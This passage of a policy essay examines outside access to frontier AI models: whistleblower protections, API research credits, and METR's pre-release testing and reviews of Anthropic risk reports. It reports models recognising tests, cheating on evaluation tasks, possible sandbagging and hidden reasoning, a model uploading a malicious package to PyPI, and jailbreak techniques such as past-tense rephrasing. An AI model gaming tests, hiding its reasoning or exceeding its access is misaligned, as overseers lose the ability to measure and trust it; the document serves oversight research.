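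It is still disputed whether the three broke clear rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. To judge this, an outsider would need Korbak's messages to METR, his instructions about what METR could see, and the record of Wang's request to the IT department. Only OpenAI is sure to have all of these. It may have decent reasons to keep a personnel investigation confidential, including the privacy of the people involved. But the public must then rely on either OpenAI's summary of unreleased evidence or the word of the three, who have an obvious interest in the outcome.

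The 2026 dismissals had a precedent in 2024, when Woo and Palazzolo reported, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that OpenAI had told him he was being fired, and not just warned, because of a memo he had written about the company's security. Two cases don't establish a policy of retaliation, but they do suggest that "mishandling information" can cover anything from theft to a disagreement about what outside researchers may read.

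### What the law protects

Lawmakers have since dealt with part of the 2024 letter's complaint about whistleblower law. The main measures differ in whom they cover, what a report must be about and who may receive it.

| Measure | Who is covered | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with power to investigate |
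| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including former staff and contractors | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's superiors |

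SB 53 improves on the situation in 2024 because employees can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the threshold is high, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

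An employee may think that the company's risk report is too confident, for example because the tests were rushed and colleagues who raised doubts were outvoted. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so managers who honestly reached a defensible conclusion have not violated it. The employee may also be unable to point to a specific danger, because the worry is that nobody looked hard enough to find one. The employee's judgement would be very useful to outsiders, but disclosing it is probably unprotected.

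SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. It does not cover telling a journalist, the public or an evaluator such as METR, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, although a report to his managers about a sufficiently grave danger could.

European law gives more protection to workers who go public. It protects a worker if the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, or if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. However, the disclosure must still concern a breach, and these rules are of little use to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

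Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it was still before Congress at the end of that year. It would provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights. It would protect people nationwide who report serious dangers to officials, but not those who take a concern straight to the public.

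### How much outsiders can learn from employees

Whistleblowing can bring out evidence that companies would not volunteer. OpenAI had little reason to release its exit agreements, and because Piper obtained the documents, nobody had to rely on a former employee's account of their contents.

Warnings about future danger are usually much harder to check. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York City's council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward,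 then asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

That is a lot of influence for a forecast. Coxon's experience is a good reason to listen, but a legislator can't easily tell how much of the warning rests on what Coxon saw inside the companies and how much on arguments that have been public for years. Some listeners will instead discount all such warnings. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 partly over limits on what he could publish, noted that people often dismiss the industry's warnings as hype, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

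The people who speak are also a skewed sample, since an employee who has seen the same evidence and isn't worried has no reason to resign over it. Everyone else's silence is ambiguous because some disagree with the warning and others are protecting their jobs and shares. Outsiders face a similar problem with corporate disclosure when they cannot tell a firm with no evidence from one that is hiding it. The more an employee risks by speaking, the less anyone can infer from others' silence. The dismissals at OpenAI probably made this worse, even if the company was right about every fact, because the researchers reported that colleagues had become afraid to speak and nobody outside knew which conduct the company had judged unacceptable.

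Most employees can also speak out only once. Korbak described a security guard taking his badge and walking him out of the building. A former employee gets no new inside information, and what they already know about the company's models goes out of date within months.

Companies have a serious case for confidentiality. It keeps secrets from rivals and attackers, and it can also help safety work inside the company. If employees could pass documents to outsiders whenever they thought it right, a sensible company would show its documents to fewer employees, and fewer people would be able to notice a problem. Evaluators, too, will probably see more when the company trusts its staff to follow the agreed procedure. OpenAI made a similar point when it wrote that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and Hilton and colleagues had themselves accepted that trade secrets need protection.

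These are good reasons to have rules about what employees may share and with whom, but weaker reasons to let the company alone judge whether someone broke the rules or whether an employee's concern is justified. An independent reviewer could read Korbak's messages to METR and publish only a conclusion. The 2024 letter proposed something similar for safety concerns, a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 instead sends external reports to the attorney general and federal authorities. They can investigate retaliation, but most of them employ few people who could tell whether a training run has made a model's reasoning text unreliable.

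## Research access through the API: the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes

Anyone in a supported country can study a released frontier model by opening an account and paying for API access, without help from anyone inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that covers part of this cost for selected researchers. Far more people can apply to these programmes than could test a model from inside a company. But the grants only pay for queries to models that the public can already use, so recipients see no more of the evidence than paying customers do.

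### What the programmes offer

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supports work on responsible deployment, risk reduction and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic's narrower External Researcher Access Program supports work on the safety and alignment topics the company considers most important. Alignment research studies how to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend. The terms below come from OpenAI's grant page as of August 2026, its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*

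| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | People at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment |
| Grant | Up to $1,000 in API credits | $1,000 in API credits, more in rare cases |
| Models | Any publicly available model | The standard public models |
| Reviews | Four times a year | First Monday of each month |
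| Time limit | 12 months, with no extension | Not stated |
| Usage rules | Same as for other customers | Same as for other customers |

OpenAI judges whether a proposal fits its research priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. It particularly wants to support researchers with little money. Credits arrive four to six weeks after a review ends, so someone who applies just after the June review may not receive them until October or November.

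Anthropic has had thousands of applications in one week. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Earlier, in May 2024, a researcher could email two or three sentences about a project and expect an answer within a few business days, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*

Neither company's programme pages give the share of applicants accepted, the studies the credits have funded or the findings of those studies. The rules on publishing are also hard to establish, because OpenAI refers applicants to a separate sharing and publication policy and Anthropic's programme description does not mention publication. It is unclear whether OpenAI's programme is still running. In September 2026, *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in a commercial directory, listed it as no longer offered,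 but this may mean only that startups cannot use it.

Anthropic points out that rejected applicants can still buy API access at the normal price. The companies therefore choose which research to subsidise, but they mostly don't restrict who may do it.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, compared OpenAI and Anthropic with four other developers, using company documents and interviews with researchers. As of August 2024, Google had no comparable programme for its closed Gemini models. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, gave grants to researchers who planned to publish peer-reviewed work. It also allowed adversarial attacks on its models through the API if researchers immediately reported any output that broke its rules.

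### Studies that used the credits

Some published work did rely on these credits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined public documents from twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings between 2022 and 2025. Three of the projects used credits from OpenAI:

- IrokoBench translated three tests into 17 African languages.
- AfroBench combined 22 datasets to test models in 64 African languages.
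- Uhura translated a science test and a truthfulness test into six African languages, and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

African researchers designed all three, and the teams published independently. Their problem was keeping the work going. The IrokoBench team combined support from five short-term sources, and the AfroBench team made a smaller version of its test so that others could afford to run it. Adan and colleagues found that none of the company programmes that supported these projects offers long-term access that renews automatically.

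Adan and colleagues rated the independence of all three teams as "partial". Only two of the twelve projects were rated "high", and neither depended on credits from an AI company. One had a foundation grant, and the other used university computers and paid for cloud services itself. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team whose supplier can withdraw its credits scores lower by definition. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not show that credits changed anyone's findings. But a team that needs another grant next year has some reason not to annoy the company that awards it. Several of Uhura's co-authors also worked for OpenAI.

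These projects also measured how well models work in neglected languages, which is valuable but provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. All of them tested models after release, when their results could no longer affect the company's decision to release.

### What researchers said they needed

The best evidence on what API access leaves out is the 2023 paper *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. In it, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager recorded the kinds of access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They started with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited those. The sample therefore leans towards industry, with 37 papers from private firms and 18 from academia.

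Of the 37 company papers, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used openly available models. API access alone was enough for just six of the 66 papers. Five were evaluations, which mostly need a model's answers, and one tested how well models withstand unusual or hostile inputs. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, largely because most involved fine-tuning (training an existing model further). None of the 25 interpretability papers did either, because studying what happens inside a model requires inspecting and often changing its internals.

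These figures cover the work researchers managed to do with the access they had, and the interviews give a better idea of what they gave up. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they pursued. One said their laboratory had passed over "entire projects" to avoid the limits. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but had no practical way to fine-tune a large model.

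A third researcher was interested in how models keep track of variables, for example when a user says that *x* will stand for a certain word and then keeps using *x*. The strongest closed models did this easily, but outsiders could not look inside them. The open models, which outsiders could examine, did it badly, so there was little mechanism to find. Open models have improved a great deal since 2023, so fewer projects should fail for this reason now.

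Eight interviewees also complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. In one published study, the author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings, and learned only after publication that the assumption was false. More queries to the model would not have prevented the mistake, because the missing fact was in the company's training records.

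Bucknall and Trager proposed a dedicated "research API" with five extra features:

1. more information about each model and its training
2. the probabilities behind each word the model produces, and control over how it chooses among them
3. stable versions that remain available after newer models come out
4. fine-tuning
5. families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Neither company's credit programme offers any of these as an extra.

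### A worked example

Suppose a researcher at a small university wants to know whether a new model helps people with laboratory work on a dangerous virus. The researcher has 200 troubleshooting questions, and trained virologists answer them correctly 40% of the time. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

If each answer costs 50 cents, a $1,000 grant pays for 2,000 answers. A researcher can then run a proper experiment, asking every question ten times, varying the wording and automating the whole test.

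**Refusals.** Suppose the model consistently answers 30 questions correctly and 50 wrongly, and that it refuses the other 120 or a filter blocks them. Someone who asks plainly and accepts a refusal gets correct help on 15% of the questions. But the researcher also wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It might get none of the 120 right, or all of them, so its score without safeguards could be anywhere between

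30 ÷ 200 = 15% and (30 + 120) ÷ 200 = 75%

The model could be much worse or much better than a virologist. Asking each question a hundred times would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the refusals.

**Getting around the safeguards.** Researchers whose questions are refused can rephrase them or try known jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists misuse and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the topics the company wants researchers to study, but they must still follow its usual rules. Anthropic also gives researchers no exemption, and acts when an organisation's prompts break its rules too often.

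Suppose the researcher uses the jailbreak and gets answers to 60 of the 120 refused questions, 40 of them correct. If the jailbreak itself doesn't make the answers worse, the range is now 35% to 65%. That is progress, but the range still includes the virologists' 40%.

**Hidden reasoning.** The model's 70 wrong answers may reflect a lack of knowledge, or the model may have detected a dangerous topic and withheld the right answers. A full chain of thought could help the researcher tell these apart, but API users often cannot see one. If the model was withholding answers, even the 65% upper limit may be too low.

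**No altered versions.** The researcher could learn more by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. Anthropic's programme does not cover fine-tuning, which the company offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, on 2 July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and it has scheduled the last step for 6 January 2027. Microsoft kept fine-tuning available for GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, but only to customers who had started by the end of March 2026. The researcher could fine-tune an open model instead, but would then be measuring a different model.

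**Replication.** Another laboratory may be unable to repeat the study if the company has withdrawn the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers lose all access to a model on its shutdown date. An OpenAI email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for several versions dated March 2025, about 16 months earlier. A study can easily take that long from first query to publication. Even while a version remains available, the company may change the filters around it. Harrington and Vermeulen cite image generators from OpenAI and Google that added text to users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse. An outsider who compared results from before and after such a change could easily, and wrongly, attribute the difference to the model.

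The researcher can still publish a useful lower limit on the model's ability. The public version answered 15% of the questions correctly when asked plainly, and at least 35% after a jailbreak. A score of 45% after the jailbreak would have shown that the model could outperform the virologists on this test. But the researcher cannot show that the model is safe, because that requires an upper limit. A tester with a helpful-only version could ask the same 200 questions and measure the model's ability much more directly.

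### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

A researcher who tries to get around a model's safeguards may also lose access to it, because a safety researcher and a criminal testing the same jailbreak look alike to the company. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller developers, Inflection and Midjourney, had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of people who were testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and did not refund them. Suspensions seem to have been rare overall, but researchers may still avoid topics that could lead to one.

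Researchers also worry about the law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information do not break this law merely by using their access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think a researcher who gets harmful text out of a model through an ordinary account has arguably only broken the terms of service. That seems right, but a letter from a company's lawyers would still worry a doctoral student.

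Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Researchers would register their identity and plans in advance, and the company would check these before banning a flagged account. Independent reviewers would hear appeals within a guaranteed time. Alternatively, several outside organisations could each hold an API key, vouch for researchers they know and take responsibility for misuse.

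In August 2024, OpenAI's terms gave a legal safe harbour to people who look for conventional security flaws, and Anthropic's gave a more limited one. Neither clearly protected people testing whether a model would produce dangerous content. OpenAI now tells safety researchers who believe it suspended them in error to appeal through its help centre, but it does not promise an independent reviewer or a deadline.

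Anthropic also runs a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report jailbreaks, and can exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, provided that the employee starts the approval process. Relying on an employee is a sensible way to check that researchers are genuine, but it gives the least protection to those with the fewest ties to the company. Longpre and colleagues had a "strong impression" that knowing employees also made it easier to get into OpenAI's programmes.

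Companies reasonably object to a broad safe harbour, because an attacker can also register a research plan. Checking thousands of applicants would be expensive, and one mistake could be serious if the model can help with a weapon. Outside organisations that vouch for researchers would reduce this risk, though they might favour people they already know.

AI companies have exempted a large group of testers from bans at least once. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models for a public red-teaming event with 2,244 participants, and set up access so that inappropriate prompts would not lead to bans. The organisers provided secure laptops and a process for reporting findings. The models of 2023 were much less capable than today's, so companies would have good reason to be more careful now, but the event shows that they can suspend the usual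 penalties under supervision.

With a perfect safe harbour, the researcher in the worked example could try jailbreaks without fear of a ban, but the model would still refuse and its reasoning would still be hidden.

### Access to use a model and access to study it

Companies sometimes describe generous offers to scientists as research access. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free access to its frontier models for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions. Anthropic's AI for Science Program gives API credits to scientists, mainly in biology. These offers may do a lot for science, but they are meant to help people use a model in their own work. Similarly, Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software.

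Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the offer did not address the central request of people who study AI itself, which is for model weights and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps to prevent misuse. This is a strong argument against letting people download the weights, since a company cannot take them back. It is a weaker argument against letting vetted researchers run experiments on a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether this could be done without revealing how the company had designed the model.

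A grant's terms can specify whether researchers may use their access to evaluate models. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot distributes donated computing power and model access to researchers. OpenAI gave the pilot up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic gave ten researchers access for projects on climate change and excluded evaluations of its Claude models.

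Even AI safety fellowships do not necessarily give fellows more to examine. OpenAI's fellowship provides API credits and computing power but no access to the company's internal systems, according to crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship*. Anthropic announced its own fellowship in 2024, offering funding and six months of mentoring from its staff. Fellows probably learn a good deal from the mentoring that they could not learn through an API, but the programme had places for only 10 to 15 people.

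### The case for cheap and open access

The credit programmes still matter, because they have advantages that deeper arrangements lack.

The programmes cost the companies very little. A company could give a thousand researchers $1,000 each in API credit for $1 million at list prices, and its actual costs are probably lower. No company could supervise that many outsiders in its offices. A single grant is small for a test that needs long or repeated runs, but the companies could increase it without taking on any new security risk.

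The programmes also reach people a company would be unlikely to invite inside. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts who tested GPT-4 before its release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Such a group is unlikely to notice that a model gives false answers in Hausa. Developers also tend to recruit outside testers for the dangers they already worry about, whereas someone with an API account can look for a problem that nobody at the company has thought of. That access is enough for some important discoveries, such as the finding that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's refusals.

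Finally, API researchers have more freedom to publish than people who test models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies expect strict confidentiality from pre-release testers. A researcher who has used only the public model has seen no company secrets, so the company has little reason to control the paper. For their research API, Bucknall and Trager wanted companies to share sensitive details only with trusted researchers who agreed not to pass them on, and they acknowledged that this could limit what those researchers published.

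Another benefit of testing the public model is that it is the one people use. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company could supply a slightly different version through a special research service. They recommend that anyone testing the safety of a released product use the same interface as everyone else, even if better access exists for other work.

Their main complaint is that the companies decide who gets help. They would prefer an independent body to award credits and judge requests for deeper access. Researchers at Stanford had earlier proposed a review board for this purpose, but it could only make recommendations, which the developer could reject. Harrington and Vermeulen doubt that voluntary access will be enough and suggest a legal duty modelled on the rights that EU platform law gives to vetted researchers.

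## Outside testing of unreleased models, from GPT-4 to METR's four-company report

Research through an API usually starts only after a developer releases its model. A few private organisations test models earlier, by agreement with the developer. METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, has published a great deal about how these agreements work. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation. Its early testers mostly queried a model and recorded what it could do. By 2026, METR was also reading companies' confidential safety arguments and testing their most capable internal models.

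### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR published its first results, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. Its testers had earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released and could not fine-tune them. They also tested Claude 2 before its release that year, but early access then seems to have stopped for about a year. METR's next model report, on GPT-4o, came out in August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model.

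Cooperation later became more regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model reports up to September 2026, including pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them. METR produced the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. The list includes no Google or Meta models. METR accepts no payment for this work but depends on the companies for access and free use of their models.

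In its early testing, Google gave several outside groups a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Google paid the groups, some of which worked full time and others one to three days a week. They designed their own tests but had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs but could not look inside the model. Several weeks now looks generous compared with the days that some testers told Axios they were getting in 2026.

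Early access also takes up the developer's time. Anthropic said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff. While rebuilding its systems before a launch, a company has to keep a stable, secure copy of an unfinished model running for a few outsiders. This takes real effort, though little compared with training the model.

The information that came with the models improved too. For its test of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or deny. It later published a similar list that it had sent to Anthropic. The assumptions included these:

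- The developer had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best seen inside the company.
- The chain of thought that METR saw was the raw text, and the developer had not trained it to look acceptable to people.
- The developer had not seen the model, or any earlier checkpoint, deliberately doing badly in tests.

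If any of these is false, a low score may be weak evidence about what the model can do. A tester with black-box access has no good way to check most of them.

### What a black-box test can miss

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to examine and alter a model's internals so they can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also argued that auditors need access to documentation, data and other material about how the developer built the model.

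Some of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 10,000, and that a tester gives it 1,000 tasks. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that the tester sees nothing wrong is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

If a model takes a dangerous action in about 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it a million tasks should expect about 100 dangerous actions. A tester who sees none in *n* independent tasks can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 1,000 tasks, that limit is 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 dangerous actions in a million tasks.

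A capable model might exploit this deliberately. Anthropic has tried to test whether its models could misbehave so rarely that no misbehavior would appear in testing but some would in a larger deployment. It had no confidence in the result for Claude Opus 4.6, because it had not drawn out the model's full ability at the task.

More queries would reduce the purely statistical problem, but they wouldn't help much if the model behaves well only when a particular feature of the test is present. Access to internals might help here, because an evaluator could look for the mechanism behind bad behaviour instead of waiting for it to occur. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a whole frontier model. Deeper access would therefore give evaluators more ways to find a problem, but they shouldn't expect it to prove that a model is safe.

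### When the model suspects a test

The arithmetic above assumes that the model treats a test like any other task. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, undermines this assumption.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI published this result with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown. The two percentages come from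 different testers and different scenarios, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

A model may also note that a scenario looks artificial and then act exactly as it would have anyway. But if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the test loses most of its value. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of 1,000 tasks, only the other 40 provide evidence about how it behaves unobserved. If the model passes all of them, the tester can only put the failure rate below about 7%, rather than below 0.3%. Even that is optimistic, because the 40 tasks that fooled the model probably aren't typical.

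The 96% figure is at least visible. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4, METR raised a worse possibility, that a model might learn during training to recognise a test without writing the thought down. Anyone reading the chain of thought would then underestimate the problem. METR suggested measuring directly whether a model can tell tests from real use, ideally after fine-tuning it for that task. Outsiders with only API access usually can't fine-tune the latest models.

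A model that always suspects it is being tested creates a different danger. It may act recklessly on real systems because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. More realistic tests would help with the first problem but not this one.

Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Developers know about the problem too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

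### Reading the company's private case

An evaluator can also read a developer's full risk report, including the parts the public does not see. METR did this for four Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and October 2026. It agreed with the company's conclusion each time but became noticeably less satisfied with the evidence.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already public, and considered nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR began its official review on 20 August and received the last version it assessed on 26 October, more than nine weeks later.

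According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the risk report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR could also talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

In its checklist answers, Anthropic had indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR followed up to ask for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later disclosed the same kind of problem in the training of Mythos.

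Something similar happened in 2026, after Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company identified the transcripts containing a fourth while assembling material to share with METR. An outside reviewer can evidently help a company learn more about its own models just by requesting records.

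METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in 2025 was over what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that simple reasoning, such as recognising a test or concealing a bad motive, might not need any written text. It considered this unlikely to create a significant risk in a model as limited as Opus 4. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how complex an act of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, would have to be.

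METR could not verify some of what Anthropic told it. Anthropic gave it estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR had no direct way to check them. To catch any misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. It had completed one interview by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but limited evidence. METR had largely taken the checklist answers on trust and could not publish them, so readers had to rely on its judgement.

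METR thought the redactions were reasonable. The redacted passages covered technical details of data filtering, training and differences between models, which could have helped competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of some redacted material that supported its conclusions. The review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft but 9 minor and 3 significant ones when published, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime.

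The next review, in March 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report and on Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections, both about evidence.

METR thought Anthropic's alignment tests were too weak to rule out dangerous goals, because the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR had also found the model cheating on METR's own tasks. It counted 19 cheating runs for Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.5, though it had not searched for them in exactly the same way.

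METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the system card, five had initially thought this likely or already possible, and changed their answers when the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The same worry applies to Anthropic's later remarks about its Mythos Preview survey.

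The private evidence eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR downgraded one significant concern to a minor one after Anthropic described how it had checked its training environments for incentives to seek power. But details of how much the model's scale and training had changed made METR less willing to infer from Opus 4.5 that Opus 4.6 would behave well. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage. These probably meant that Opus 4.6 was worse at sabotage than reported, which was reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

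Readers of the review learn only part of this. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained this privately and METR dropped the issue, but the review does not give the explanation. In such cases it is an improvement that a second organisation has seen the evidence, but everyone else still has to trust what they are told.

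Anthropic then revised its report, and METR wrote a second review that listed two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original, explaining that it assessed the report as METR first received it. This was sensible, since a review of only the corrected version would have made Anthropic's unaided work look better than it was.

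**May 2026.** METR's review of Anthropic's February case on automated research was harsher. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the small survey behind this claim and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, suggested that the model could not do so. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

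METR added a similar qualification to the March review, saying it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence about unreleased models. If a company had shown METR the same reports about a model used only internally, METR might not have been able to endorse the conclusions.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of that case. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods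 would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That last finding is the best argument for letting outsiders read the private version. In 2025, METR found that the redactions were fair and that the missing details did not undermine the company's conclusion. A year later, someone who read only the public text would have formed too favourable a view of the company's monitoring.

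Anthropic could have blocked publication of at least two of these reviews. In March it held a general veto over publication and a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's public report. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction concerned one minor issue, which METR reworded to reveal less about training. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto. Anthropic still had a veto in October because it had engaged the reviewers before announcing new terms for outside evaluators, but it made no redactions.

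A veto that a company never uses can still affect what reviewers write, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. The March agreement included a useful safeguard by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked publication, people would at least have known that the review existed.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of a company's report starts from the claims and evidence the company chose. In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR wrote the risk assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

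The process went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought.
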